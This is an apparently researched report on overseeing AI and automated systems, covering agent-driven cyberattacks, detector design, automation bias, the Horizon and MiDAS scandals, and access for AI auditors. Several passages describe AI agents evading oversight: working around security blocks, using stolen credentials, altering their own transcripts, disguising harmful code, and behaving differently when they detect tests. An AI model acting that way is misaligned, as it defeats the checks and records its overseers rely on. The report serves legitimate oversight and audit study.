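In Operation Snowball, an agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre. The campaign was almost certainly a crime. Malbear Labs, a non-profit that studies malicious software, published its findings on 8 November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash with instructions that overrode the model's safety training.

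The operator chose the range of computers to attack and put three of them off limits. Many of the operator's other messages were as short as "Go on". When security software blocked one attempt, the agent changed its approach without asking. Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, said the agent was not rogue, because it did exactly what its operator had set it up to do (Știrile ProTV, *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*).

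This division of labour is becoming more common. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a criminal who used Google's Gemini to control eight computers in a dental clinic. Over a month, he wrote 11% of the text in their exchanges and Gemini wrote the rest. The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks* cites a Taiwanese research firm as saying that state-linked Chinese hacking groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. Malbear thought Snowball's operator was probably Chinese but did not connect the campaign to a government.

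An operator's intentions make little difference to a network's defenders, because in both cases the agent tries many small steps at any hour and adapts when something fails, without waiting for a person. The cases differ more in the evidence available. OpenAI could read what its agents had written while they worked, whereas Snowball's victims had only the traces on their own machines. Malbear found the agent's transcripts during a routine search of the internet because the operator had left them in an unprotected folder.

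Those transcripts are also limited as evidence. The agent reported reaching millions of patient records, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that Malbear's account does not say whether anyone checked this with the victims. It is also unclear whether the agent got into all 13 organisations.

### Why good detectors raise so many false alarms

Both OpenAI and Hugging Face had software that raised alerts, but harmful events are so rare that even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms.

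Suppose a large organisation records 10 million events a day, such as logins, file openings and messages between programs, and 100 of them are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of harmful events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises

100 × 0.99 = 99 true alarms

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 102 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each one, a day's alarms take about 840 hours, which would occupy 105 people on eight-hour shifts. With far fewer people, the organisation has to ignore most of the alarms, and staff who have seen a hundred false ones in a row will be inclined to dismiss the next.

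The general formula uses three numbers. Let b be the share of events that are harmful, s the share of harmful events that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

In the example, only 1 in 100,000 events is harmful (b = 0.00001), so the false alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate s. Catching every harmful event would add one true alarm, while halving the number of harmless events wrongly flagged would remove 5,000 false alarms.

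The simplest way to lower the false alarm rate, f, is to set the detector to raise an alarm only on stronger evidence. That also lowers s, the share of harmful events it catches. A stricter setting might cut the false alarms to 100 a day but catch only 60 of the harmful events. An agent that works in small, ordinary-looking steps would be among the first things the detector missed.

### Combining signals

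A better way is to look for several weak signs together. Suppose the organisation adds a second detector with the same error rates, and raises an alarm only when both flag the same event. If their mistakes are independent, it now gets

100 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98 true alarms

9,999,900 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10 false alarms

It misses one more harmful event than before, but about nine in ten alarms are now real. Each flag multiplies the odds that an event is harmful by 0.99/0.001, or 990. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000, rise to about 1 to 100 after one flag, and reach about 10 to 1 after a second.

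The weak point is the assumption that the detectors raise false alarms independently. One detector might look for programs that read many files, and the other for large transfers of data. A harmless nightly backup does both, so it sets off both detectors. If the second detector also flags a tenth of the first one's false alarms, about 1,000 of them remain, and fewer than one alarm in ten is real. Combining detectors works better when they watch for quite different things, such as an unusual login, a new destination for data and an administrator account that nobody requested.

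Hugging Face used a version of this method, with a language model doing the sorting. Its success shows that the approach can work, but the company has not published its false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many harmless events its staff also had to examine.

OpenAI's warnings show that signals can also come from people. Together, the sighting in late May, the scan in June and the outage in July would have been much harder to explain away than any one of them. They could all have gone into the same file, but no detector could combine them while different groups of staff held them separately.

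### Giving each agent its own identity

Analysts can add up an agent's suspicious actions only if they know which agent took them. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for the package service, so a log of activity under that login doesn't identify which of them took an action.

Suppose the organisation's 10 million daily events come from 10,000 agents that produce 1,000 events each, and all 100 harmful events come from one agent. The first detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events, so an ordinary agent gets about one flag a day, while the harmful agent gets about 100. If analysts investigate only agents with ten or more flags in a day, they will find the harmful agent on the first day. An ordinary agent would reach ten flags by chance about once in nine million days, so with 10,000 agents the analysts would have about one false alarm every two and a half years.

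Now suppose all 10,000 agents share one account, while the detector and the events stay the same. The harmful agent raises that account's daily total from about 10,000 flags to about 10,100. Chance alone moves the total up or down by about 100 on a typical day, so the analysts would see nothing unusual.

Real cases are more complicated than this. Flags tend to come in groups, because an ordinary agent that starts a new job may set off dozens in an hour. The harm may also be spread over many agents. If 100 agents each carried out one harmful action, each would have about two flags that day, which is not enough to stand out. In the attack on Hugging Face, which involved around 700 agents, analysts would also have needed to notice that agents with unrelated tasks were contacting the same places.

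A separate identity also lets the organisation give an agent narrow permissions. The chlorine-ordering agent needs only the stock records, one supplier's website and an email account. If it has its own login, the company can block everything else, and any attempt to open customer records is a clear warning. The same attempt would look normal if the agent shared a login with the billing agent.

Identities don't help if an agent can use someone else's. The agents at Hugging Face used real users' credentials, and after OpenAI removed the shared login in early July, agents found a way to use the package service without logging in. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends giving each machine account as little access as possible, using credentials that soon expire, and watching for accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human".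 If credentials expired within an hour, that would limit what an agent could do with any it found. Many companies are far from this, since Arrakis's study found access keys that never expired.

### How far to trust the logs

All of these methods depend on accurate logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, so investigators need to check transcripts against an independent source. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. If so, the company had a reliable copy, but an investigator with only the agents' version could have reached false conclusions.

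A log can also be accurate but incomplete. Hugging Face's figure of 17,600 covers only the actions it could recover, mostly from records on an outside computer the agents had used, so the true number may be higher. The outside researchers also warned that their data left out a small part of the agents' communication, and that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the data.

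Comparing the two companies' records provided the strongest confirmation. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and an outside account that the attacker had used to store files. OpenAI had separately found the same account, along with the credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled. The water company could similarly compare its agent's log with the supplier's list of orders and the bank's list of payments, neither of which the agent can edit.

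## Why people inside an institution miss or defend a system's errors

A water company can find a false entry in its agent's log by comparing the entry with outside records, but only if somebody doubts the log enough to check. Staff rarely check when a system is almost always right. Once they have acted on a mistake, they may also have reasons to defend it.

### How an error becomes an official fact

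Suppose the company uses a model to estimate consumption when nobody can read a household's meter. The model estimates 90,000 litres for a couple who used 9,000. This mistake can become an official fact in four steps:

1. The estimate enters the couple's account, where it looks like any other reading.
2. Staff act on it. The billing office sends a bill, adds a late fee and passes the debt to a collector, and nobody asks how the model arrived at the figure.
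3. The couple have to show that they did not use the water, although the company holds most of the relevant data.
4. A call handler treats their complaint as one customer's dispute and closes it.

The file now contains a bill, two reminders and a collector's report. All four are based on one estimate, though they look like separate pieces of evidence.

Handling complaints one by one also hides the pattern. Suppose the model overcharges 600 households in a year and they all call. If 40 handlers each take 5,000 calls a year, each hears this complaint about 15 times, or once in every 333 calls. Someone who read all 600 complaints together would soon notice that they all involved estimated readings.

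### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task. Students who watched the gauges without help responded to 97% of the events that mattered. Students with a reliable but imperfect automated aid responded to only 59% of the events that the aid failed to flag. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though working gauges contradicted it.

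Recent experiments with AI advice give a more mixed picture. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 cases (9.0%), and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment did not measure errors of omission, the kind a reviewer is least likely to notice.

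Following a machine's wrong advice doesn't prove bias, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a stricter measure that counts only the cases where someone had the right answer and gave it up for the machine's wrong one.

How much automation bias a study finds depends a lot on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no evidence of it used experts doing work that matched their jobs. When studies of experts at their real tasks did find the bias, it was much weaker.

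Expertise offers only partial protection against an AI's errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also cites Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later gradually returned to their old habits. An organisation that tests its reviewers in the first month may therefore learn little about how they will behave in the second year.

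### When human review catches errors

People correct more errors when doing so is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they already viewed AI favourably. An office creates the same obstacle when it lets staff approve a decision with one click but requires a written justification to reject it.

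According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce overreliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out from scratch. An explanation that points to a line in a contract helps because the reviewer can read that line, whereas a fluent paragraph about why an applicant seems unreliable gives the reviewer nothing to check it against.

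Another remedy is to have reviewers decide each case before they see the AI's recommendation. This reduces over-reliance, but reviewers then have to do the whole job, which removes most of the saving that led the organisation to buy the system. A compromise is to require this only for a random sample of cases.

Supervisors also need a way to tell careful reviewers from careless ones. If a system makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 98% of the time. The organisation can add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds 30 of 50 planted errors catches 60% of them and would probably miss about 8 of the 20 real ones, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

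None of this helps a reviewer who lacks independent information or the authority to overrule the system, and the people who doubted the British Post Office's accounting software lacked both.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Sub-postmasters run local post offices in Britain, mostly as independent business people. In 1999 the Post Office began moving their accounts onto Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon sometimes made a branch appear to hold less cash than it should. In one case the High Court examined, a sub-postmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a transfer of £8,000. The screen appeared to freeze, the sub-postmaster pressed a key repeatedly, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left a false shortfall of £24,000.

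The Post Office treated such shortfalls as real debts and demanded that sub-postmasters pay them. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself for theft or false accounting. Many who called the helpline later recalled being told that nobody else had the problem.

The Post Office also insisted for years that nobody outside a branch could alter its accounts. This claim made any shortfall look like the result of carelessness or dishonesty by people in the branch. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that Fujitsu staff had changed branch data remotely. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete data in branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. He also found that the original version of Horizon had not been at all robust.

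Courts convicted more than 700 sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2015, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* gives around 1,000. The higher totals include cases that other prosecutors brought. The public inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

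The rise in convictions alone should have prompted questions. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* reports an average of six convictions a year in the seven years before Horizon. There were more than 700 over the next 16 years, an average of over 40 a year. Sub-postmasters might suddenly have become less honest, Horizon might have exposed thefts that paper accounts had missed, or it might have been reporting losses that didn't exist. An organisation that had just bought the system would prefer the second explanation, and each conviction then seemed to confirm it.

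An institution may defend a system that its employees know, or should know, makes errors. The longer it has acted on those errors, the more it has to lose by admitting them. The inquiry's first volume concluded that Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon was capable of errors, as Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed its independent investigators, Second Sight, and closed its mediation scheme. It then spent more than £100 million trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. By then, admitting the fault would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions and exposed the Post Office to large claims.

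The Court of Appeal began to overturn convictions on a large scale in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024, but the dispute continues. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish telling the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program. The government had already agreed to compensate Capture's victims.

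### The presumption that computers work correctly

English criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. This made the third step, in which the accused person has to disprove the record, part of the law. A sub-postmaster could challenge the presumption in principle, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of bugs, and the Post Office did not disclose it to the people it was prosecuting.

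As Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty*, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, consulted on changing this rule in 1995. The Post Office supported the change and called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly. The repeal of section 69 took effect in 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began.

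Paul Marshall, a barrister cited in Solicitors Journal, says the reform relied on a false belief that most computer errors are either visible to the operator or caused by the operator. Horizon's errors were often neither. A sub-postmaster could enter every sale correctly and see only an unexplained shortfall at the end of the day.

The old rule, section 69, might not have prevented the convictions. Fujitsu employees vouched for Horizon at some trials, and the Post Office could have met the rule by calling such witnesses more often. Full disclosure of the known bugs would have helped defendants with or without the rule. But section 69 would at least have made the prosecution raise reliability in every case, including those where the defendant had no expert and did not know what to ask for.

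The presumption remained in place despite attempts to remove it in 2026. The Ministry of Justice had sought views on reform in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed to abolish the presumption and admit disputed computer evidence only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the proposal after the minister offered to work through court rules and guidance instead, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, accepted this for the time being but said it left an "absurdity" in place.

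The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rule changes on computer evidence for consultation, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). It also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made on 29 June, did not amend the part on hearsay, where changes of this kind would belong.

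The committee's worry is reasonable, since phone records and camera footage appear in many trials. But Chakrabarti's proposal would still have let in computer evidence that nobody challenged. Arbuthnot also quoted a letter from the minister that described stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and he pointed out that criminal justice in those countries still functioned.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

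Horizon produced figures and people decided whom to prosecute, but Michigan automated the accusations as well. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect dishonest benefit claims. In many cases, no employee examined the finding before it took effect.

One of its methods was to average a worker's wages over three months. Suppose a builder earned $1,300 a week for six weeks, lost his job, and correctly claimed benefits for the next seven. His employer reported wages of $7,800 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $600 a week, so he appeared to have been working throughout the weeks he claimed benefits.

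A federal appeals court described what happened next in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), taking the claimants' account as true at that stage of the case. MiDAS sent the suspect a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked. If the person didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS automatically found fraud. The state could then demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the sum, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

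Many people had to disprove an accusation they had never seen. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the unemployment agency had failed in 2014 to give proper notice to people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time.

The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS covers only some of its cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud. The agency first reviewed 22,427 that the computer had decided by itself and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%. Open Minds similarly mentions that fraud was upheld in only 8% of appeals, but people with a strong defence are more likely to appeal, so that figure is weaker evidence about the accusations as a whole.

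A later batch had a much lower error rate. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of another 28,000 cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Wage averaging accounted for 72% of those reversals. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many did not. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have broken the rules, but the agency had accused them of fraud without the evidence to show it.

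Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The reviewers looked at many cases together and asked for evidence from outside the system, which is why they found errors that the original process had missed.

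### What carries over to AI

Horizon was accounting software and MiDAS applied rules that people had written, so neither was a modern AI system. Engineers could trace a duplicated transfer to a fault in Horizon's code, and an official could read MiDAS's averaging rule and see why it was wrong. A trained model may have no faulty line of code or written rule to find, so the technical history of these cases is a poor guide to how AI will fail.

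The institutional causes do not depend on the type of software. A benefits office could put an AI's fraud score into a claimant's file, let staff act on it, and answer each complaint separately, as Michigan could with a written rule. AI might make this worse by giving a plausible reason for every decision, which a busy official could mistake for evidence. It could also help, since a language model can group thousands of complaints by the fault they describe, but someone would still have to ask for that analysis and be willing to act on it.

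### Whether a human decision-maker is easier to examine

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that an algorithm can be easier to examine than a person. A manager who turns down a job applicant may lie about the reason or may not know it. An investigator can rerun an algorithm with only the applicant's sex changed and compare the results, which nobody can do with an interview. The investigator can also see what the designers told the algorithm to predict, such as sales figures or a supervisor's ratings, and whether that choice was unfair.

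Kleinberg and colleagues accept that an algorithm may conceal discrimination instead of exposing it unless certain requirements are in place. The organisation has to keep the algorithm, its training data, and a record of the choices its designers made about what to predict and which information to use. Investigators must also be able to obtain and test all of this, which raises the question of what legal rights outsiders have.

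Michigan's experience supports them. Reviewers traced 72% of one batch of reversals to a single practice, which the agency could then stop everywhere. If hundreds of clerks had misjudged claims for different reasons, there would have been no single practice to stop. In the Horizon case, where the conditions were missing, records of the system's bugs existed throughout the prosecutions but did little to help the sub-postmasters until the High Court case forced their disclosure.

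Modern AI meets the conditions less easily. An investigator can still change one detail in an application and compare the answers, but only if the supplier has kept the version that made the original decision. A language model may also behave differently if it detects that the comparison is a test. Even so, nobody can run such a comparison on a manager's memory of an interview. The method helps only an investigator who can run many cases, which a claimant disputing a single decision usually can't do.

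## What outside inspectors are allowed to see

An investigator who wants to rerun a company's algorithm with one detail changed needs either the company's permission or a legal power to demand access. How much the investigator can learn then depends on what the company hands over. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main kinds of access and argues that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had.

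### Levels of access

| Access | What the inspector gets | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Does the water company's model give a sensible forecast for a hot public holiday? | Does some untried input make the model fail badly? |
| Partial, or "grey-box" | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible answer | How close did the model come to giving a different answer? | Could a little more training bring back an ability the model no longer shows? |
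| White-box | The weights, the internal calculations and the ability to train the model further | Does the model pick up something about its users that its answers don't reveal? | Did the developer collect the training data lawfully? |
| Documents, data and staff | Training data, code, internal test results and interviews | Did the developer know about a fault before release? | How does the model respond to an input nobody has tried? |

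Casper and colleagues call the last kind "outside-the-box" access. It is separate from the other three, so one inspector might read every document without being allowed to run the model, while another might have all the weights but no training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the actual system and works regardless of the system's internal design. But the paper overstates the case when it says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. The supplier may give the inspector a different version from the one customers use, and some models now behave differently when they detect a test.

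A black-box inspector also sees only the whole product. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the inspector can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if another company uses the same model without the filter. A developer who knows the inspector's questions in advance can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

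White-box access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might slant its answers to suit a user's politics. An inspector with black-box access can collect any number of even-handed answers, but the next user may still get a slanted one. With white-box access, the inspector can train a probe to predict from the model's internal numbers whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no probe can predict this, the model probably has nothing to base a slant on.

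That inference is only as reliable as the probe, and in the auditing games, tools that examined a model's internals did not always help the investigator.

Documents and data can reveal things that are very hard to find by questioning a model. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Documents also save inspectors time, because training a model further can require settings that its developer spent weeks finding. An inspector without those settings may wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability.

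### What changes after deployment

Inspecting a model before release leaves out much of what determines its effects. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that a deployed system usually combines several models with data feeds, other software and people. The data may change, users may adapt to the system's outputs, and some will use it in ways its designers never considered. An inspector therefore needs the model and also records of what the system did and how people responded.

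There may be so many of those records that the inspector has to use software to pick out the relevant ones, and the software will make mistakes. The inspector also has to decide which uses count. If a hospital goes against the supplier's instructions and uses a scheduling tool to decide which patients are most urgent, a bad result could be due to a fault in the tool or to how the hospital used it.

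Even inspectors with the same records can reach opposite conclusions. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score was equally reliable for both groups.

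A simplified example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose there are 100 defendants in each of two groups, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. The program flags 50 people in A, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 people in B, of whom 16 reoffend. A flag is correct 80% of the time in both groups. But the program wrongly flags 20% of the people in A who do not reoffend (10 of 50), compared with 5% in B (4 of 80). More access would not settle this argument, because the two sides disagree about what fairness means.

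Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors agree on a measurable limit and then keep estimating the risk that the system is breaking it. For example, the water company could require forecasts to be within 10% of actual demand on at least 19 days out of 20. The auditor would update the estimate as new readings arrived and call for action when a breach became too likely. This method suits forecasts, which people can check the next day, but it is harder to apply to safety, which has few agreed definitions.

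The people who see a system in everyday use tend to have the least access to its inner workings. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams often have white-box access, outside auditors usually have partial access, and users and independent researchers have only black-box access. A user may be the first to notice a failure but be unable to find its cause.

### What keeps inspectors out

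Companies most often cite trade secrets as their reason for limiting access. The details of how a developer trained a model may help an inspector judge its risks, but may also be valuable to a competitor. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, said there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is partly right about trained models, because their source code reveals little about their behaviour, but that is a reason to give inspectors the weights and data too.

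Governments restrict access through security classification. Only people with a clearance can inspect a classified system, and they usually cannot publish what they find. Even if an inspection is thorough, outside specialists cannot check its methods, and operators of similar civilian systems may not learn about a fault that their systems share.

Contracts can split a system so that nobody can show an inspector all of it. Suppose one company supplies the water company's forecasting model, and another, the integrator, connects it to the ordering agent. The supplier can show an inspector the model but has no record of the orders. The water company has the orders but not the weights, and a confidentiality clause may forbid it to share the supplier's documents. If the forecasts stop matching what the agent expects, all three companies can truthfully report that their own part works. The water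 company could avoid this by writing the same inspection rights into both contracts before it buys anything, when it has the most bargaining power.

Even with good access, an auditor who is paid by the company and hopes to be hired again has a reason to avoid harsh findings, and the company can shop around for a lenient auditor. Financial auditing has the same problem. Casper and colleagues describe the American response to it, which includes common standards for registered auditors and legal rules against conflicts of interest. When they wrote in 2024, AI auditing had no widely adopted norms.

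### Reasons to limit access

Wide access has dangers. Once someone has copied a model's weights, the developer cannot get them back. Casper and colleagues cite research in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed language models' safety measures, and a thief with the weights could do the same. Usage records may contain customers' private messages, and an agent's logs may contain passwords. An audit that describes a security flaw helps attackers until somebody fixes the flaw.

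Inspectors can do much of their work without taking a copy of the model. A developer can let them run white-box tests remotely on its own servers and send back only the results. Such a system is hard to design because the results can reveal the model's weights. Inside a model, each weight multiplies a number from an earlier step. If an inspector learns that the number was 4 and the product was 12, the weight must be 3. Enough results of this kind would let someone rebuild the model without downloading its weights.

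Inspectors can also develop their tests on a mock model, and the developer then runs those tests on the real one. Or they can work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. They think inspectors who also sign confidentiality agreements could pose no more risk of leaks than employees do. Employees may even pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

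These dangers justify controlling who sees the material and where. They do much less to justify letting a company veto an inspector's conclusions, because those can usually be published without revealing weights, passwords or private data.

### Six days inside OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis.

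OpenAI chose the period the inspectors could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it had arisen in training. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The inspectors could therefore explain much of what the agents had done, but not why OpenAI took so long to stop them.

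The outside inspectors read the agents' unedited reasoning and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They had extensive documents and data on the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, but they could not query it because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. As a result, they could not test how it would have behaved in other circumstances.

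OpenAI's choice of data affected what the inspectors could conclude. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is likely to miss agents that used the message board but took no part in the attack. After the inspectors described the gaps in this data in their drafts, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check its coverage, the inspectors took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Other inspectors could use this method when they cannot search a company's servers, although here OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

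Time was a greater obstacle than secrecy. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a short piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word). Even at two million tokens each, the full set would contain about two billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 130,000 hours to read it, or about 65 working years.

The inspectors therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under an innocent description, and the model failed to make clear that the agent had acted maliciously. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

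OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the inspectors' private report, and removed some details of how the main model was trained. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They stood by their findings but admitted that they had drafted the account and handled redactions partly with a concern about discouraging other companies from inviting inspectors. METR was unpaid but not fully independent, because it still needs companies to let it in.

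### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had much less information when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of the risks from its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of that assessment. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions after seeing the company's comments.

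Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

By the time the review appeared on 20 October, Anthropic had announced better terms for future work. CNA reports that six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have weaker terms.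 SecureBio, for example, which is reviewing the risks from biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

Under the new terms, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot send them away.

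A review with wider access followed in November. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data, as well as its private report, for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up research and development. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

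METR had also disagreed with Anthropic when it had less access. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR used some non-public material to assess the company's February report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public version. So an inspector that depends on a company's goodwill can still criticise it, at least when the company has agreed to let the criticism be published.

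### What the law compels

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the strongest inspection powers of the laws discussed here, but some of those powers have not yet taken effect. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for AI systems used in high-risk areas such as hiring, credit and water supply.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, it can demand documents and request access to a model, including its source code. It can then evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3%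 of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

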